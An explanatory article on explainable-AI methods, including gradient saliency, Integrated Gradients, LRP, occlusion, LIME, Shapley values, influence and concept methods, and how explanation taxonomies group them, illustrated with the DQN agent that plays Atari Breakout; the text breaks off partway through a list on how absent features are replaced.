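# Saliency, influence, concept and interpretable-by-design explanations of deep networks, and their use on reinforcement-learning agents

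## What is being explained: a network, its training and an agent that acts

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways for people to understand why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of the field's work concerns deep neural networks, because nobody writes the rules by which such a network turns an input into an output. A training procedure sets the network's numerical parameters, hundreds of thousands of them in a small network and billions in a large one. Methods for explaining deep networks fall into four main families: some attribute an output to features of the input, some attribute it to training examples, some relate it to concepts that people can name, and some build a model whose workings a person can read directly.

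Researchers devised many of these methods for classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as photographs into labelled categories. An agent is harder to explain because its actions change the situation it meets next, and it learns from the results. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces such agents, now has uses from robot control to large language models.

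### Networks, activations and two kinds of gradient

A deep network is a function, f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The output is a list of scores, such as one for each possible label in an image classifier. The network computes this output through a chain of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights from θ, and most layers then apply a simple non-linear function, often the rectifier, which replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. These change with the input, even after training has ended and the parameters are fixed.

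*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a network small enough to lay out in full. Its input is a stack of four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The input passes through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The first has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4. A layer of 256 units combines their results, and the output layer gives one score for each action available in a video game. For a game with four actions, the network has roughly 680,000 parameters. The group, at DeepMind, trained the same design on seven Atari games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that had learned one game could not play another well. Because only the parameters differed between these networks, a diagram of the architecture explains little about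 what a network does.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. A classifier's loss is low when the correct label gets a high score. Training also uses a gradient, a list of the rates at which one quantity would change if each of many others changed slightly. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This step is repeated on further examples.

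The families of explanation differ in what they take the gradient with respect to. For example, the Atari network gives a score to the action "left". The gradient of that score with respect to the input has 28,224 entries, one per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter while the network stayed the same. The gradient with respect to the parameters has about 680,000 entries, which measure how the score would change if the parameters changed slightly and the picture stayed the same. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers, computes both gradients.

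The input gradient describes how a trained network's output depends on the image it is given. The parameter gradient helps connect that output to the training data, because a training example affects the network only through the parameters it helped to shift. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that credit input features from methods that credit training data, and argue that the two differ more in perspective than in technique. That seems right about the mathematics, but the two perspectives answer different questions. A list of important pixels does not tell someone which past games the agent learned a habit from. Some concept methods use the gradient with respect to the activations of a middle layer. All of these gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so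 they may not predict what would happen if a whole object vanished from the screen.

### An agent that plays Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Farama Foundation's *Breakout* lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. The player has five lives, and each brick destroyed earns points that depend on its colour.

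Reinforcement learning divides such a game into time steps. At step t the agent receives a state sₜ, a description of its current situation, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment, here the game, then returns a reward rₜ and a new state. Mnih and colleagues used the four most recent frames as the state. A single frame shows where the ball and paddle are but not where the ball is heading, as Lawrence University's *Learning to play Atari games* explains. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so at Atari's 60 frames a second it made about fifteen choices a second. The reward was the change in score, but during training the researchers set every positive reward to 1, so a brick counted the same whatever its colour.

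The policy, written π, is the function by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A rollout is a recorded stretch of play under some policy: states, actions and rewards in order. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. For an agent that makes fifteen choices a second, the same γ would shrink a reward half a minute away to about a hundredth of its size.

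Three further quantities build on the return.

- The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

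The four output scores of the Breakout network are estimates of Q, one for each action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Under such a policy, V equals the highest Q, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has an advantage of zero or less. The training loss is the squared difference between the estimate for the action taken and a target, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Because the target depends partly on the network's own estimates, it changes as the parameters change, whereas a classifier's labels stay fixed.

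After 10 million frames of training, the agent averaged 168 points at Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player and 1.2 for random play. The game ends at 864 points, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026).

### How an agent differs from an image classifier

An agent's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. When the Breakout agent moves left, the paddle is further left in the next frame, and a few frames later the ball bounces off it or drops past it. A small change to a policy can therefore take the agent to quite different parts of the game. Mnih and colleagues found that average reward, which they used to track progress, fluctuated during training because slight changes to the weights altered which states the agent visited.

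Feedback about an action can also arrive thousands of time steps later, whereas each of a classifier's training images comes with its own label. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that a later version of the agent playing Breakout learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball could bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from above. In Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the network's value estimate rises before the reward comes, from about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks to about 21 when it is about to break through, and then above 23 once the ball is through. A move that helps to dig the tunnel may earn nothing when the agent makes it, because its benefit comes from bricks that are still standing in the frame the network receives.

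A classifier learns from a dataset assembled before training starts, but an agent learns from experience that its own policy generates. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a network whose highest-scoring action is to move left. Its training samples then come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if its preference switches to moving right, the samples shift to the right as well. They feared that such feedback loops could trap the parameters in a poor solution or make training diverge, so they stored the last million frames of experience and trained on random samples of them, which averages over many past versions of the policy. This weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes the remaining problem as a "circular dependency between data and model".

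An agent's actions affect the data it later trains on, so it is ambiguous to ask how the agent would differ if one moment of play had been left out of its training. We could keep all of its later experience the same, or let the altered agent play on and gather different experience. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that these two counterfactuals coincide when the data are fixed in advance and differ when the learner shapes its own future data.

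### "Why did the agent move left?"

Every family of explanation methods can be used to ask why the agent moved left, but the answer depends partly on the other actions. The agent moves left when the score for "left" is higher than the other three, and a reason for "left" to score well may be an equally good reason for "right" to score well. Sometimes the scores differ widely. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the 2015 paper shows a moment at which the estimate for "up" stays high while the estimate for "down" falls to −0.9, because going down would lose the ball. A little later, the ball is about to pass the opponent and every action has nearly the same value, so there may be little reason for the agent to choose "up" over the other actions.

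Some of an agent's moves are not chosen by its network. Mnih and colleagues had their agent act at random 5% of the time, even when they measured its final scores. The current version of the Breakout environment repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent has chosen. It helps to rule out both causes before explaining a move.

The question also asks about a single decision, which makes any answer to it a local explanation. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports this distinction among several that researchers use for agents. "The ball was falling to the left" would be a local explanation, and "it keeps the paddle under the ball and tunnels up one side when it can" a global one. The global statement could be true of the agent in general and still fail to account for this particular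 move. (One can also ask about something other than the action, such as the agent's score or its prediction of that score, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, do.)

Explanation methods also differ in when the explaining happens. A post hoc explanation is produced after training and doesn't change the model's computation. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a policy written as a short list of rules, needs no separate explanation, at least in principle, because a person can read the computation itself. Saulières calls such models intrinsic.

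Any kind of explanation can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In Breakout, for example, a spectator might suppose that the agent moved left to reach bricks worth more points. This is plausible because bricks of different colours are worth different points, but it is false of the 2013 agent, whose training rewarded every brick equally.

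Jacovi and Goldberg's own example has higher stakes. A judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also argue that people's success with an explanation is poor evidence of its faithfulness, and illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the readability of models that are interpretable by design as a claim that needs testing like any other.

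How to test it is the difficulty. If people already understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong, they would not need the explanations. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and these rest on assumptions. One that Jacovi and Goldberg identify is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. For agents this looks doubtful. Two Breakout networks could press the same buttons throughout a game, one by following the ball and the other by replaying a fixed sequence that happens to work. (Mnih and colleagues thought that a rival method relied heavily on sequences of that sort.)

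Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests may capture different aspects of it and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

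## How explanation methods are grouped, and which methods resist the grouping

The four families differ in what they credit for an output. Suppose the output is the Breakout network's score for "left", and someone wants to know why the agent moved left.

- Feature attribution gives each input feature i a number φᵢ(x), its contribution to the score. The answer is a heat map over the frames, perhaps brightest at the ball and the paddle.
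- Explanation by training examples points to past data. Some methods give each training example j a number ψⱼ(x), its influence on the score, and others simply show a person similar cases. The answer might be forty earlier moments at which the agent moved left under a falling ball and then scored.
- Concept-based explanation looks in the network's activations for a property that people can name, and usually measures how the score depends on it. The answer might be that a middle layer represents "ball falling to the left", and that the score for "left" rises as this signal gets stronger.
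- A model that is interpretable by design lets a person read the parts that computed the output. The answer is the rule that applied, such as "if the ball is left of the paddle, move left".

A single network could yield a heat map, a set of past moments and a concept score for the same move, and all three could be correct. A rule-based explanation needs a different agent, one whose policy was built from rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes interpretability, which is a property of a model, from attribution, which is an operation that splits one prediction into contributions. The four-family grouping is therefore slightly untidy, because it puts a class of models beside three classes of operations on models. All four families can still be sorted by what gets credit for the decision, since in a readable model the credit goes to a rule or a coefficient.

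### The usual axes

Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, first separates models that are interpretable by design from post hoc methods. It divides post hoc methods into model-agnostic ones, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific ones, which use its internal workings. It then divides the model-agnostic methods into local and global. According to *GFGE* (2026), researchers still commonly organise explanation methods along these lines.

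The axes help rule out methods. For example, someone who can only send queries to a company's model cannot compute its gradients. But the axes don't determine what kind of explanation a method gives. For one prediction, an input gradient identifies pixels while an influence score identifies past games, even though both are post hoc, local and model-specific.

The categories also overlap, as Molnar points out. Linear regression is a standard example of an interpretable-by-design model. To explain one of its predictions, we can multiply each feature's value by its coefficient and subtract the average of that product over the data. The result, wᵢxᵢ − wᵢx̄ᵢ, is the feature's Shapley value, which textbooks usually classify under post hoc, model-agnostic methods. Readability is also a matter of degree. A person can understand a small decision tree as a whole, but may be able to follow only single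 rules of a long decision list.

*A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) merges the categories of more than 70 surveys into one scheme. One entry is the "object of explanation", which can be the model's processing, its inner representation, its development during training, its uncertainty, or the data. Heat maps are listed under processing, concept vectors under inner representation, and influence functions (which estimate the effect of a training example) under development during training. These closely match three of the four families. Readable models, the fourth family, are in another branch, which concerns the model being explained. The data entry covers techniques that picture a dataset before any model exists, which fall outside the four families because they do not explain a network's output.

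### What Speith found wrong with existing taxonomies

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some papers sort methods by functioning, or how they extract information from the model. Others sort by result, such as feature importances, surrogate models or examples. A conceptual taxonomy sorts methods along independent dimensions, such as whether an explanation is local or global, and a mixed taxonomy combines elements of all three approaches.

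Speith's strongest evidence is a table showing where different papers put the same methods. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both score input features. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure. Different papers class LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as feature importance. The first two labels mean much the same thing, but a newcomer would not know that.

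A worse fault of the mixed taxonomies is that their categories overlap. They typically list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as separate categories, but LIME plausibly belongs in all four, because "visual" describes a format, "local" describes a scope and "feature relevance" describes a result. Some of these taxonomies also have no category for model-specific methods that are local or visual, although gradient heat maps are both. Adding dimensions does not solve the problem by itself. Sokol and Flach list more than 30, and Speith objects that nobody can get an overview from so many.

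Speith's remedy is to treat functioning, result, scope, stage and output format as separate dimensions, and to let a method have several values on the same dimension. Part of Speith's criticism applies to the four-family grouping, because its categories are few and overlap. A method that fits two families therefore needs a stated reason for being placed in one.

### The same techniques on different objects

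Zhang and colleagues support their claim that attribution methods differ more in perspective than in technique by arranging the methods in a grid. The columns are input features, training data and components, where a component is a part of the network such as a neuron, a layer or a subnetwork. In every column, the task is to find a function that scores each item's contribution to the output f(x). The rows are three techniques: perturbation, which changes the item and observes the effect on the output; gradient, which computes a rate of change; and linear approximation, which fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which items are present. The table below gives one method for each combination.

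| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion: cover part of the image with grey | Leave-one-out: remove an example and retrain | Activation patching: restore one component's activation in a corrupted run |
| Gradient | Vanilla gradients: differentiate the output with respect to each pixel | Influence functions: estimate the effect of leaving an example out, without retraining | Attribution patching: estimate the effect of patching from gradients |
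| Linear approximation | LIME: fit weights to the presence of image regions | Datamodels: fit weights to the presence of training examples | COAR: fit weights to the removal of components |

Researchers have applied the same measure, the Shapley value, to features (SHAP), training examples (Data Shapley) and neurons (Neuron Shapley). It averages an item's marginal contribution. Each marginal contribution takes far less computation for a pixel than for a training example, because the pixel requires only running a trained network again, while the training example requires training a network again. For the Breakout agent, this is one pass through a small network compared with another 10 million frames of play.

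This grid has no column for concepts. Component attribution comes closest, because a concept in a network is a pattern of activations, and Zhang and colleagues discuss methods that attribute outputs to directions in activation space as well as to single neurons. But one of the Breakout network's 256 hidden units could strongly affect the score for "left" without anyone knowing what it responds to. A concept can also be present in the activations without affecting the output. For example, a linear probe might read the colour of the bricks from the activations of a policy whose actions don't depend on colour. A concept method therefore has to connect activations to something people can name, and show separately that the output depends on it.

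This shows that the four families have no natural place for components that nobody has named. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation, mainly studies such components. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of networks and sorted them by the part explained: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. Their scheme is better for an engineer who wants to modify a network, but it leaves out input attribution altogether, so it could not replace the four families here.

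### Six hard cases

Many networks compute **attention weights**, numbers that set how much each part of the input counts when a layer combines information. Schwalbe and Finzel class attention maps with self-explaining models, because the network produces them as it runs. *DeformAr* (2025) reports a taxonomy by Zhao and colleagues in which attention-based explanation is its own category, beside feature attribution, examples and concepts. Grouping methods by what receives the credit puts attention weights with feature attribution whenever someone reads them as the importance of parts of the input. They then need the same tests as any other heat map, because although the network used the weights in one layer, later layers may have discarded what that layer passed on.

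ProtoPNet, an image classifier, scores how closely patches of a picture resemble prototypical patches it has learned, and bases its answer on those scores. Grouped by output format, it explains by example, but Schwalbe and Finzel place it among self-explaining models, and Molnar puts a similar network, ProtoViT, under interpretability by design. Their grouping seems right, because the comparison is part of the computation. A high similarity score also doesn't show that the training image behind the prototype influenced the answer, since the network might give the same answer if retrained without that image.

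**Concept bottlenecks.** A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, group such models with TCAV, a post hoc concept method, because both use concepts. Bottleneck models belong with interpretable-by-design models if methods are grouped by the stage at which explanation happens. Even the stage can be unclear, since Schwalbe and Finzel describe "semantic bottlenecks" that researchers insert into a network they have already trained. These still count as interpretable by design because the output has to pass through the concepts, which makes the concepts a readable part of the model's structure rather than just something an observer found in the activations.

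**TCAV.** This method finds a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept, and uses gradients to measure how a class score changes along it. Its technique is similar to the vanilla gradient. Speith found it classified as a "concept model" in one taxonomy and as a "meta-explanation", a summary of other explanations, in another. Speith would call it a feature relevance method whose features the user defines. That describes the output fairly, but TCAV belongs with the concept methods because it can fail in an additional way. The direction for "ball falling to the left", unlike a pixel in the input, depends on the examples someone chose to define it.

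**Features found by sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations using only a few active units at a time. Researchers call these units "features", though they are not input features. Zhang and colleagues do not count the method as component attribution in the strict sense, because it learns new components instead of crediting existing ones. Another method can then score the components it learns. On the criterion of credit, a unit joins the concept family once someone has named it and checked the name. Until it has a name, it falls into the gap described above. In TCAV, by contrast, a person names the concept before looking for it.

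**Counterfactual inputs.** A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had the ball been further right, the agent would have stayed still". Surveys classify counterfactuals less consistently than any other method. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists them among example-based methods, alongside influential training instances. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists them among local techniques, alongside Integrated Gradients and LIME. Speith counts them as feature relevance, and Molnar says they fall "somewhere in the middle" between methods that divide a prediction among all the features and methods that vary one feature at a time.

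Counterfactuals are called example-based because they give the user a complete alternative input. That input need not have occurred in training, so they do not belong to the family of methods that explain through training examples. They are closest to feature attribution because they change the input, but we would not count them as members of that family because they do not give each feature a score, which its strict definition requires.

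### Should technique come first?

Since so many methods share techniques, perhaps technique should be the main division. The best argument for this is that methods that share a technique also share its faults. Zhang and colleagues observe that perturbation takes too much computation when there are many pixels, examples or neurons to perturb. Gradients give only a first-order approximation in every column of the grid, and methods that rely on sampling can give different answers on different runs. Someone who knows how a technique fails on pixels therefore knows what to suspect when it is applied to neurons. The grid's empty cells also show where new methods might be developed. For instance, researchers have used second derivatives to attribute outputs to features and to training data, but Zhang and colleagues list no such method for components.

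However, grouping methods by technique does not give cleaner categories. LIME perturbs the input to fit a linear model, so it belongs in two rows of the grid, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of datamodels. The taxonomies that swapped Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT differ on technique, but both classify them as methods that score input features.

The object determines the question and, more importantly, what evidence would show an answer to be wrong. We can test a heat map by covering the ball and running the network again, but to test a claim about a past game, we would have to train the agent without that game.

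This point matters more for agents. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* argues that disagreements in data attribution are usually about which counterfactual someone is studying, and seldom about how well a method estimates it. A researcher has to specify what to perturb (such as a stored experience or a whole episode), whether the agent's later experience stays the same, and which outcome to measure. Two researchers who make these choices differently could apply the same gradient technique to the same agent and answer different questions.

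Speith thinks a classification needs both functioning, which suits people who develop methods, and result, which suits people choosing a method for an application. Someone who wants to know why an agent moved left can sensibly choose the object first and then compare the techniques available for it.

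## Crediting input features: gradients, removal and Shapley values

To explain the Breakout network's score for "left", a feature attribution method assigns a number to each of 28,224 pixel values. Some methods compute these numbers from gradients, and others remove parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Most of the methods below fix a fault in one of these two approaches, and a function of one or two variables is often enough to show the fault.

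### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case in which attribution is easy. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the entries of the gradient:

φᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

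Their saliency map shows the absolute value of this number at each pixel and takes one backward pass to compute. They differentiated the raw class score rather than the probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. The same choice arises with an agent, where a map for the raw score of "left" leaves out anything in the image that only lowered the score of "right".

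To test whether the maps found objects, Simonyan and colleagues turned them into boxes and entered a competition for locating objects in photographs. Their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, not object locations.

Plain gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a possible reason. When they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, the gradient at a single pixel swung widely, although the network's classification stayed the same. They therefore averaged the gradient over n copies of the image, each with random noise εₖ added:

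φᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

SmoothGrad's maps were clearest when the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. The researchers evaluated the method visually, inspecting 200 images and judging its maps more coherent than those of two other methods. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might matter to the network, in which case smoothing would hide accurate information about what the network uses.

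A gradient is a rate of change, whereas a contribution is an amount. In a weighted sum, pixel i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the total, and the equivalent for a deep network is **gradient times input**:

φᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

These maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph. A pixel with value zero also gets no credit, even if the network relies on it. If zero stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background shows nothing on the ball, although the classifier recognises it correctly.

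**Saturation** is a more serious problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1 and only x can be responsible for it, but the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. SmoothGrad also gives roughly 0, unless the noise is large enough to push x below 1. A Breakout network could have the same problem if its score for "left" had levelled off because the ball was already far to the left.

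**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, b = 0 and x = 2, so the line runs through the points 2α. The slope of f is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by x − b = 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. With several features, the scores always sum to f(x) − f(b). This property is called completeness and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct sum. A user can check the total and add points if it is off.

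Completeness doesn't say how to divide the total, since a method that gave all the credit to the top left pixel would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, so they argued from axioms instead. These include:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
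- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that play the same role in the function, and have the same values in the input and the baseline, get the same score.

Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's claims that only Integrated Gradients satisfies such axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a specified class of methods.

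Even a sound uniqueness proof does not determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. In Breakout, however, a tunnel through the wall of bricks is black, like the background. Pixels that match the baseline get a score of exactly zero, so the tunnel would get no credit even if it was the reason the agent moved.

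**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) passes the output score itself back through the network. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and each unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ, its activation times the connecting weight. The basic rule shares out Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output score back through its layers, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. On a ReLU network with no bias terms, this variant reduces to gradient times input. DeepLIFT, a related method, distributes the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input.

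The weakness of both methods is that their scores can depend on how someone happened to wire the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

They compute the same function, and at (3, 1) both output 1. The basic LRP rule, with constants left out of the sums, gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. (Sarpong and Commey list LRP and DeepLIFT as implementation-invariant under their standard rules, which is hard to square with this example.)

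**Grad-CAM** gives a coarser picture. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of grids, Aᵏ, each recording how strongly one filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) weights each grid by αₖ, the average over all positions of the gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, and adds them up:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Software then stretches the result over the image. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that counted against the class, and the values don't add up to the output. The grids also limit resolution. In the 2013 Breakout network they are 9 by 9, so one cell covers an area much larger than the ball.

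### Taking features away

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the results.

The simplest method is **occlusion**, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find the parts of a scene that affect a classifier's output. They slide a grey square across the image and score each position by how much the output falls when the square covers it.

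Occlusion fails when two features can substitute for each other. For example, suppose f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) and a removed feature is set to 0. At (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, although removing both would lower the output to 0. Something similar could happen in Breakout, where the ball appears in all four frames that the network receives. Covering it in one frame might not change the output because the other three still show where it is.

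One remedy is to hide many parts at once, in random combinations. **RISE** does this with N random masks. If zᵢ is 1 when feature i is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and p is the probability that it is visible, then

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ f(masked input) × zᵢ / p

This is roughly the average output over the masks that leave feature i visible. In the max example with p = 1/2, each feature scores 1, which is better than zero. But an irrelevant third feature would score 3/4, since the output is 1 under three of the four ways to mask x₁ and x₂, so only the differences between RISE scores are meaningful.

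**LIME** fits a simple model to the masked outputs. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of patches, and records the network's output each time. It then chooses a function g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ that makes the following quantity small:

Σ π(z) × [f(masked input) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for masks that leave more of the image intact, and Ω penalises explanations that use many patches. The coefficients φᵢ are the scores. If we apply this to the max example with equal weights on all four masks and no penalty, both coefficients are 1/2. This division seems fair, but φ₀ is 1/4, so the fitted model predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1.

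### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in game theory removes that discrepancy. A group of players earns a joint payoff, and the problem is to divide it fairly. In feature attribution the players are features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

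where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in output when it joins the features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution over all orders in which someone could reveal the features.

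For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs can change from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) in two orders. In each order, the feature that changes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2, and the two values sum to the change in output.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v with all features present minus v with none.
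- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the scores.

The proof starts with a game whose value is 1 if every feature in a given group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives no credit to features outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally among those inside. Any game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines the credit in all the others. For example, the maximum is the game for {x₁} plus the game for {x₂} minus the game for {x₁, x₂}, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before.

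In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this into mainstream machine learning as **SHAP**. They showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three older methods all use the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the explanation matches the model's output at the input, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same.

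Exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP uses LIME's regression without the penalty, and weights a mask that leaves s of the d features visible by

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces an exact fit when no features or all features are present. With every mask included, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. In practice, users sample the masks and usually group pixels into patches.

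Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy similar axioms but can still disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because changing either feature alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it.

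### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so a removal method has to put something in its place. There are three common choices.

- **Fixed baseline:** give the absent features the values they have in one reference input.
- **Marginal distribution:** draw the absent features from the data, ignoring the values of the features that are present, and average the outputs.
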